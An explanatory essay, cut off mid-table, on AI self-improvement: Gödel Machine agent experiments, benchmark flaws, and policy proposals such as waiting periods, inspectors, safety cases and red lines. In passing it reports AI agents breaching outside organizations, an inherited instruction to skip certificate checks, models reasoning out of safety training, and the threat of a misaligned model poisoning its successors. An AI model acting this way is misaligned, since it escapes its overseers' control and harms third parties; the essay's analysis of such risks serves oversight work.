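SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to have serious faults. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had screened its tasks and judged them solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organization Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page in September 2026.

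Faulty tests lower the scores of early and late versions alike, so they can't explain a gain of 30 points. Leaked problems are harder to rule out because, although the underlying model stayed the same, better tools may have helped it use solutions it had already seen. Zhang and colleagues suspected that SWE-bench was in the training data and thought Polyglot was less likely to be.

### What the archive and the self-editing contributed

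Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with parts of the method removed or replaced. In one variant, the original agent wrote every edit, so later versions never used their improved skills to modify the system. Another always built on the highest-scoring version. A third had no archive and always built on the latest version that could still edit code.

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot (sample) |
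|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. The agents' improvement at modifying themselves mattered less. When the original agent wrote every edit, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot, so this improvement accounts for at most the remaining 11 and 10 points.

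Even that may be too generous, because the variants cost less than the full system, though they ran for the same number of iterations. The paper gives costs for two of them, the one with a fixed editor and the one with no archive, at about $10,000 each. The full system cost more partly because its method worked. A larger share of its new versions could still edit code (51.3%, compared with 32.5% for each of those two variants), and every working version needs further testing. But it is unknown what the variants would have scored with another $12,000.

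Chance is a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the variants' scores vary about as little between runs, a gap of 10 points is probably not due to chance.

### The edits behind the gains

The best SWE-bench agent was only six edits away from the original. The first three added the check for empty or test-only solutions, the partial file viewer and the exact-text replacement command, which makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. After those three edits, the score had reached 40.5%, about two thirds of the way from the original agent's 20.0% to the best agent's 50.0%.

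The fourth edit dealt with long conversations. When the agent filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, it now summarized everything except the last two messages and continued. With the fifth edit, the agent wrote up to three candidate solutions, ran the project's existing tests on each, and used a model to choose between them. The sixth showed the agent the earlier candidates and their test results before it tried again, and used a model to choose only when there was a tie.

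An experienced programmer would recognize all six changes as sensible ways to get better work out of a language model, and people had already built similar features into other agents. How the changes were implemented also mattered. An earlier version tried to make file editing more precise too, but it kept the old overwrite command, added a complicated set of options to it, and scored only 23.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the more successful version had already inherited the ability to view part of a file.

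Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both, along with all their descendants, including the best agent. This is the best argument in the experiment for keeping an archive, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants each change justified before the next one begins.

The best Polyglot agent developed similarly. It gained commands for replacing text, inserting text and undoing an edit. It also made up to three attempts at each task and read the test results between attempts. Later changes to its code made those results more detailed, with separate code for interpreting test output in Python, JavaScript and Rust.

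### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues moved finished agents to other models and tasks, without further self-modification, to test whether the agents had merely learned the quirks of one benchmark. If so, their improvements should disappear in the new settings.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the original when both ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The newer model did no better than the old one with the original tools, which suggests that the tools were limiting its performance. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, nearly matching the agent that had evolved on it. Memorized answers to Django problems are unlikely to explain that result.

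The Polyglot agent did much worse. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%. On Polyglot itself, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, gains of about three tasks each out of 225. Zhang and colleagues cite these gains as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but differences this small are very weak evidence. It seems more likely that much of what the agent had learned compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

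### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Other groups have extended the same design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the program chooses which version to build on. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that approach and changed the evidence an agent sees before it modifies itself.

In the two earlier systems, each edit starts from one failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell a lasting weakness from a one-off mistake. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of comparison. An agent can search its attempts at several tasks for a recurring problem. It can also compare its own failure with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. If that agent succeeded, the first one tries to work out what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code. Both comparisons reuse logs already in the archive, so they require no extra testing.

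The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from 2026. Each system had a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3%. On a similar sample from Polyglot, the Mendel version went from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley version reached 77.9%.

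The lead on SWE-bench is just three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs. The lead on Polyglot is more convincing. Removing the comparison across tasks lowered the Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing the comparison across lineages lowered it to 74.6%, which is below the Huxley version's score. Learning from other lineages may therefore account for most of the advantage.

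The improvements also carried over better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's had on Polyglot. When Liu and colleagues moved the agent that had evolved on Polyglot to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 96.9% of all 225 tasks. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it solved 26.7% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% for the original agent and 13.3% for the Huxley version's agent. Liu and colleagues also closed a gap in the earlier design by keeping the private tests and their results away from the agents throughout the process.

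### The condition attached to the safety claim

Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. They conclude that the work stayed within safe research bounds because the models of the time were limited and safeguards such as the sandbox were effective. In an appendix, they write that they are confident the work was "never unsafe", but that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

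They also acknowledge that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, the process could make a small problem worse with every generation, and that repeated edits could make the agent's code too complex for people to understand. Liu and colleagues also ran their agents in isolated containers with no network access, but did no dedicated safety audit of the resulting agents.

The first of the two reasons has weakened quickly. In the Mendel experiments, a small model from 2026 solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks before the agent had modified itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks after two weeks of self-improvement. The agents and task samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but models are clearly less limited than when Zhang and colleagues made their argument. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a current model has to rest the safety case on the sandbox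 and the monitoring, or find new evidence that the model is too weak to do harm.

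## The case for going ahead at a limited pace

A sandbox limits what a changed system can reach while it runs, but it doesn't give people time to understand that system before it starts work on the next one. Some researchers and company leaders accept that AI will help build its successors, but want that work to go only as fast as people can study each new model. Their proposals mostly concern companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of the day, rather than small experiments on agent code.

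The idea is older than these models. In 2017, researchers who met at Asilomar in California drew up a list of principles for AI. The 22nd is that systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The principle doesn't specify these measures, and in 2026 several people tried to do so.

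### The waiting period

The most specific proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed five principles for a US law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

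The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's central passage to attack it. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code that filters data, for which AI companies have used models for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei writes that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

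He proposes a waiting period as a middle course between these extremes. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to make later frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to slow the chain reaction.

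Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports his argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

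Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that it had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei argued in his September essay that a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies spend the time on safeguards.

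Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt the last point.

### What a wait does to a development cycle

How much a wait slows a company depends on how useful the new model is. The following numbers are hypothetical.

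Suppose that developing a model takes 120 days of research with the help of an existing model, followed by a 90-day training run. The second figure is realistic: Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put current training runs at up to three months or more. A newly trained model makes research $g$ times as fast, but the company has to wait $W$ days before using it. Until then research continues at the old speed. For waits of up to 120 days, the whole cycle takes

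$$C = W + \frac{120 - W}{g} + 90$$

days. For three values of $g$, that gives:

| The new model makes research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 186 days | 189 days | 198 days | 204 days |
| 2 times as fast | 150 days | 157 days | 180 days | 195 days |
| 10 times as fast | 102 days | 115 days | 156 days | 183 days |

The wait adds $W(1 - 1/g)$ days to the cycle, which is little when new models speed up research only slightly and almost the full wait when they speed it up a great deal. This is roughly what one would want from a limit on pace. For example, a model that makes research ten times as fast instead of twice as fast shortens the cycle by 48 days with no wait, but by only 12 days with a 90-day wait.

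The result is less reassuring over several generations. If each model does research twice as fast as the one before it, the next four cycles take 150, 120, 105 and 97.5 days without a wait, and 195, 150, 120 and 105 days with a 90-day wait. After the first cycle, the company only runs one generation behind, because the older model has finished its wait and is fast enough to complete the research before the newest one becomes available. The total delay never exceeds 105 days, however many generations follow.

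A fixed wait therefore delays the acceleration but does not prevent it. To limit the pace, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as models improved. Alternatively, the law could forbid a company to start training a successor until the latest model's wait had ended, which in this example would keep every cycle at 180 days or more.

However, the wait would also make every model available for study for 90 days before it helped with the research. This benefit depends on somebody competent doing the studying. If the main worry is that a faulty model will pass on its faults, the time for study may matter more than how long the next model is delayed.

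### Inspectors and reports

Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators embedded in the company would do part of that job. They would have much the same access as employees to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, within some limits for confidentiality and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test models, and could block both their release and further training inside the company.

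Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of them. Their access has been narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests, which Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the independent evaluator METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. When evaluators can publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it, the public still has to trust their word, though it no longer has to rely on the company's alone.

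Chan and colleagues want governments to require inspection and reporting by law. They argue that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, compressing years of advances into months or less. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019.

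Their calculation rests on a quantity $r$, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further advance takes more work to find. If $r$ is above 1, the first effect is stronger and progress accelerates. Central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, and about two and a half years' worth would happen during a 90-day wait. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power might prevent this acceleration. Their practical conclusion holds even if the acceleration is only a possibility, because governments can't design an inspection system in five weeks.

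The first thing they ask for is information. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including:

- how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers
- what share of research contributions AI systems produce, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient
- who decides to give an internal AI system a wider role, how people oversee it, and what incidents have occurred

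Governments could then require independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside certain companies. The paper models this oversight on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass a set threshold of it.

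Chan and colleagues also list ways to restrain the work itself. A government could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which is more direct than a waiting period but requires an agreed measure of capability. It could require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. It could also plan with data center operators how to pause particular research workloads, so that an emergency wouldn't require shutting everything down.

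In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research organization RAND in October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues look for policy options that perform well whether AI development is fast or slow. They find no systematic reporting on how much research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. No system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Reporting suits their approach well because it is a relatively small burden if progress is slow and gives an early warning if progress is fast.

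They also treat AI systems that do research inside a company as an existing security problem. These systems have an insider's access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A waiting period gives some protection if someone uses it to look for tampering, but none against an attacker who compromises a model after the period ends.

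Inspectors can report only on research that people still take part in and understand. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers train AI systems to work with human researchers, from the first ideas through to the experiments, instead of aiming for systems that improve themselves alone. Weston and Foerster expect this to be both safer and quicker to achieve. But once a system can do the research faster without its human partners, a company under competitive pressure would have good reason to drop them, so the proposal probably needs a rule like Amodei's to keep people involved.

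### What a company would have to show

A waiting period ends on a set date whatever people have found, unless someone with authority steps in. If a safety case is required instead, the company can't proceed until its argument convinces a reviewer. Engineers in other industries use "safety case" to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

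In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in the same month Pachocki also urged companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Under Amodei's similar idea of checkpoints, a company whose model reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

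A developer might pause a run at an agreed point and claim, for example, that the model can't interfere with the monitoring of its own training. The developer would present its tests, including a red team's attempts to make the model interfere, and say what result would have refuted the claim. The reviewer could accept the case, ask for more tests or keep the run on hold. This standard is much weaker than Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof, since a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. But it is stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which only required a new version to run and remain able to edit code.

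Thresholds like these need a measure, and so does Amodei's waiting period, which applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For $N$ tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

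Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures illustrate the first problem: GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A waiting period that depended on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

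### Systems that a company never releases

The research these proposals would slow happens inside companies, often with models that nobody outside has used. Most legal duties that apply to frontier models in 2026 begin only when a company releases a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main exception. Since January 2026 it has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But they don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to others. Because the law is about disclosure, a company that files its summaries can start using a new model to develop its successor on the day training ends.

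The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market. Under a recital, which guides interpretation, they should not apply to a model used only in internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Whether this exempts an unreleased model that helps to train a commercial one is debatable, because the commercial product may depend on that work. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls but is voluntary.

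Even where a law covers internal use of AI, a regulator could receive every document the law requires and still not know how much of a company's research its models do. Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, likewise finds that the transparency mandates enacted so far don't focus on signs of progress in automating AI research.

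Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company supported several of the state transparency laws but no longer considers transparency enough. Amodei's proposed law would fill much of the gap by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

### Who writes the rules, and who applies them

Critics find it suspicious that a company head is drafting these rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own regulations on every frontier company, and that the idea was received coolly outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules made for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

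The waiting period is an odd tool for that purpose. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would never have to wait. It would also hurt the leading company most. Amodei himself writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 60 to 90 days is a large part of any lead. A company that expected to stay ahead would have little to gain from the law compared with one that feared falling behind. Another critic accuses Anthropic of having the second motive, saying that it missed its own schedule and now wants the law to hold back its rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is true.

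Other parts of the plan count against the charge of self-protection. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. An industry that wanted regulation to protect it would ask for a federal law that states could not exceed, and for compliance to exempt companies from liability. The objection is stronger on details such as what counts as a significant increase in capability, because the companies have most of the expertise needed to define it.

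Le Pogam also says that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would have the power to stop it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favored one. Officials would have little room for favoritism under a flat 60-day wait, but a lot if they could extend it. A law can't simply leave out extensions, though, because without them the fixed wait in the illustration above becomes a one-time delay. It could require the agency to publish its reasons and apply the same test to every company. Embedded evaluators who published independently would also make favoritism easier to notice.

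Even an honest regulator can be weak. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. An agency needs enough experts to tell a real assessment from one that is merely polished. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and wants the center to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. By comparison, Amazon, one of the companies in the race, plans to spend about $220 billion on capital investment in 2026.

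### The exemption for safety work

The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to give people time to study the new model and improve safeguards, and the new model may be the best available tool for that work. Anthropic's models found many of the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed. A ban on all uses would slow defensive work as much as any other work.

However, safety research and capability research overlap. Suppose a new model writes examples that teach its successor to follow instructions more faithfully. A company could reasonably call this alignment work, meaning work to make a model act as its developers intend. But the examples would also make the successor more useful, and the new model would have helped set the successor's weights during the waiting period. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and writing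 training data for safety would give it a good opportunity to do so.

A narrower exemption would avoid the worst of this. The new model could test itself, search for security flaws and analyze older models, but nothing it produced could enter a successor's training data or training code until the wait was over. This would delay some useful safety research. The delay seems reasonable, because the wait exists to keep an unexamined model from influencing the next one, and the model is no better understood when its work is meant to be helpful.

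### Whether the wait is long enough

Häggström can hardly find words for how inadequate he considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of models. He supposes that Anthropic would be unable to stop its AI after six more generations, and that progress halts during the waits. Humanity would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. The real gain would be smaller, because older models would keep working in the meantime.

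Recent incidents suggest that some faults show up within two weeks and others take longer. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and by July 20 OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. That attack was conspicuous, and Hugging Face noticed it. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations in misconfigured tests that went back to April. The public learned of these breaches months later, although Anthropic may have known sooner. Quieter faults could take longer still to find. Later versions of the Hyperagents system inherited the instruction to skip certificate checks, and it did no visible damage until someone examined the code those versions wrote.

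Reviewers would catch more problems in 90 days than in 14, but nobody has shown that they would catch enough, and they may also be unable to understand what they are examining. Amodei replies that the numbers are starting points. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and the agency could extend the legal one. This is a fair reply for the law he proposes, but a weaker one for Anthropic's present policy, under which the company alone decides when the wait has been long enough.

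Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it until its competitors must do the same. He argues that if a company believes it may be on course to destroy the world, it should take any delay it can get, whatever the others do. He wants Anthropic to abandon the project altogether.

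## The case for not starting, and the problem of rivals

Häggström demands that Anthropic give up the project, not just wait longer. With a waiting period, the work can go ahead once the time is up unless somebody with authority objects. The stricter view is that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves recursively until developers have shown that they can control the result.

### Why irreversibility matters most

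The argument starts from the claim that later versions of a system may differ from earlier ones in ways nobody chose, because a change picked for its score also brings its other effects. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that leading models have shown a number of new safety failures in the past two years, and he isn't sure that people clearly anticipated them. One of his examples is research by Yong and Bach on models that reasoned their way out of their safety training after further training on harmless problems.

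Errors may pass from an AI system to its successors. The Hyperagents system's instruction to skip certificate checks spread this way. People could read that instruction, but a model that helps train its successor could pass on a fault that nobody can read.

People may also become unable to correct the process, because it moves too fast or because the decisions become too hard to judge. Conitzer compares the reviewer to a judge who must decide whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, reviewers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system that argues for an even more capable one. Amodei accepts this premise, and warns in his September essay that the process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's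 *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

Finally, a failure may be irreversible. In a comment published with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari observes that people have learned to handle powerful technologies partly by making mistakes, and that with AI they may not get that chance. Developers can undo a bad edit by restoring an old version of an agent's code, but that doesn't remove copies that have already spread to other people's computers.

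The argument depends most on this last premise, because learning by trial and error is unacceptable only when an error could be irreversible. If people could reverse every failure, the other three premises would be reasons to test carefully, keep good records and go slowly, which the less restrictive views already recommend.

A simple comparison shows how much the premise does. Suppose that starting now carries a chance $p_0$ of permanently losing everything of value, $V$, and that starting after a delay carries a smaller chance $p_1$. If the delay itself costs $D$, waiting is better when

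$$(p_0 - p_1)\,V > D$$

A delay that reduced $V$ by 1% would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His figure is a personal judgement about AI in general, but anyone who holds a similar view should accept a long delay if it would reduce the risk. A delay in which nobody learned how to control these systems would leave the risk unchanged, with $p_1$ equal to $p_0$.

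Irreversibility is also the premise with the least direct evidence, because an experiment that researchers survived and wrote up was, almost by definition, recoverable. Forecasts also differ widely. Conitzer describes three levels of outcome if the process takes off. AI might become far better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and building new ones, while still reasoning in terms people can follow. Or it might understand the world through concepts that people can't grasp, in which case asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doubts that many people have thought hard about which of these is likely. He also notes that Anthropic, in its own essay on the subject, expects elections, drug trials and other slow processes to limit how quickly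 most people's lives change.

### What would count as control

A ban "until control is shown" needs to specify what would count as showing it. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including fixing security flaws in existing computer systems, making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity.

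Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Better computer security is a sensible condition for the first of his three levels but far too weak for the third. He wants a clear way of thinking about these outcomes before anyone starts. That is reasonable, but a legislator couldn't turn it into a test that a company could pass or fail.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by having AI systems do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes AI's help but argues that handing over all of the work is self-defeating. Building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right with today's understanding.

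### The public demands

Scientists were the first to support a limit. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among those who signed the resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its first red line, an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems at least as capable as itself, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

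The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. Developers could use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Other researchers propose these kinds of evidence for approving individual changes, but the signatories want it in advance. They also ask governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

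The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures now support its request that governments agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call doesn't endorse any particular line, but its organizers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that there was still no agreement four months before the deadline.

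On September 21, 2026, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a statement by national leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders warn that AI may develop faster than people can manage its risks, but they don't mention self-improvement. They ask companies for independent evaluation and for safety testing before deployment, and ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement isn't binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its 22 initial signatories.

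Campaigners responded with the missing demand. On September 24, a group of civil-society organizations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. They welcomed the leaders' call and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to base a common threshold on those limits and have outsiders verify it. Under their proposal, an independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when the companies use them only internally.

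Four days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, published a response to the leaders. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asks countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He attributes the request to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had written to governments and AI developers on September 14. Brakel also asks governments to invest in hardware verification technology and not to shield AI companies from liability.

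The institute's statement of November 18 is harsher and mostly concerns Anthropic. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants the company to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about the danger while telling investors that the same work is a competitive advantage. The institute cites Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI-driven acceleration. These disclosures support the charge that Anthropic is moving quickly. Aguirre's claim that "most experts" expect people to lose control has less support because he cites no survey.

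### How the wordings apply to a university experiment

None of these demands would clearly forbid a university group from repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment with a frozen model, a sandbox and 80 versions over two weeks, although one comes close.

| Source | Demand on self-improvement | University experiment |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Allowed with approval |
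| Example from the *Global Call*, 2025 | No significant self-improvement without human authorization | Allowed with authorization |
| National leaders, September 21, 2026 | None | Not covered |
| AI Safety Connect, September 24, 2026 | Governments should limit it, using a common threshold | Aimed at frontier developers |
| Brakel, September 28, 2026 | Companies should limit it immediately | Aimed at companies |
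| Future of Life Institute, November 18, 2026 | Anthropic should stop, and a law should bind its competitors | Aimed at frontier companies |

The Beijing red line has no minimum size, so it covers the experiment. The researchers approve the run and write the outer loop, which may count as approval and assistance, but nobody approves the individual edits. A regulator who required approval of each edit would forbid the experiment as Zhang and colleagues designed it. A supervised version would still be possible, since 80 edits in two weeks would mean reviewing fewer than six a day. Read literally, the words "be able to" also require a control that stops the agent from adopting an edit without permission, because a promise to review the edits would leave it able to do so.

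The example from the *Global Call* is easier to satisfy. It requires authorization but not assistance, and it applies only to significant improvement. An agent that more than doubles its score has arguably improved significantly, but a university could authorize the run in advance.

A lighter rule for this experiment makes sense given the argument for a limit. The agent's code can change in ways nobody chose, and its errors can pass to later versions, but the researchers can stop the run and return to any earlier version in the archive. The main reservation is that agent code can be moved to a stronger model. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues produced also worked well with a newer model, so a university could publish code that is useful to a company that would face much stricter limits.

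### If others go ahead

The main objection to holding back is that it achieves little if others proceed. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Semafor wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were both unlikely to slow down for the sake of red lines.

At the FAR.AI event, some people described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Others rejected the label. Conitzer, who works on game theory, tested it with a model of two parties that each decide whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 and imposes expected damage $r$ on both parties. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs, with A's first, are:

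| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
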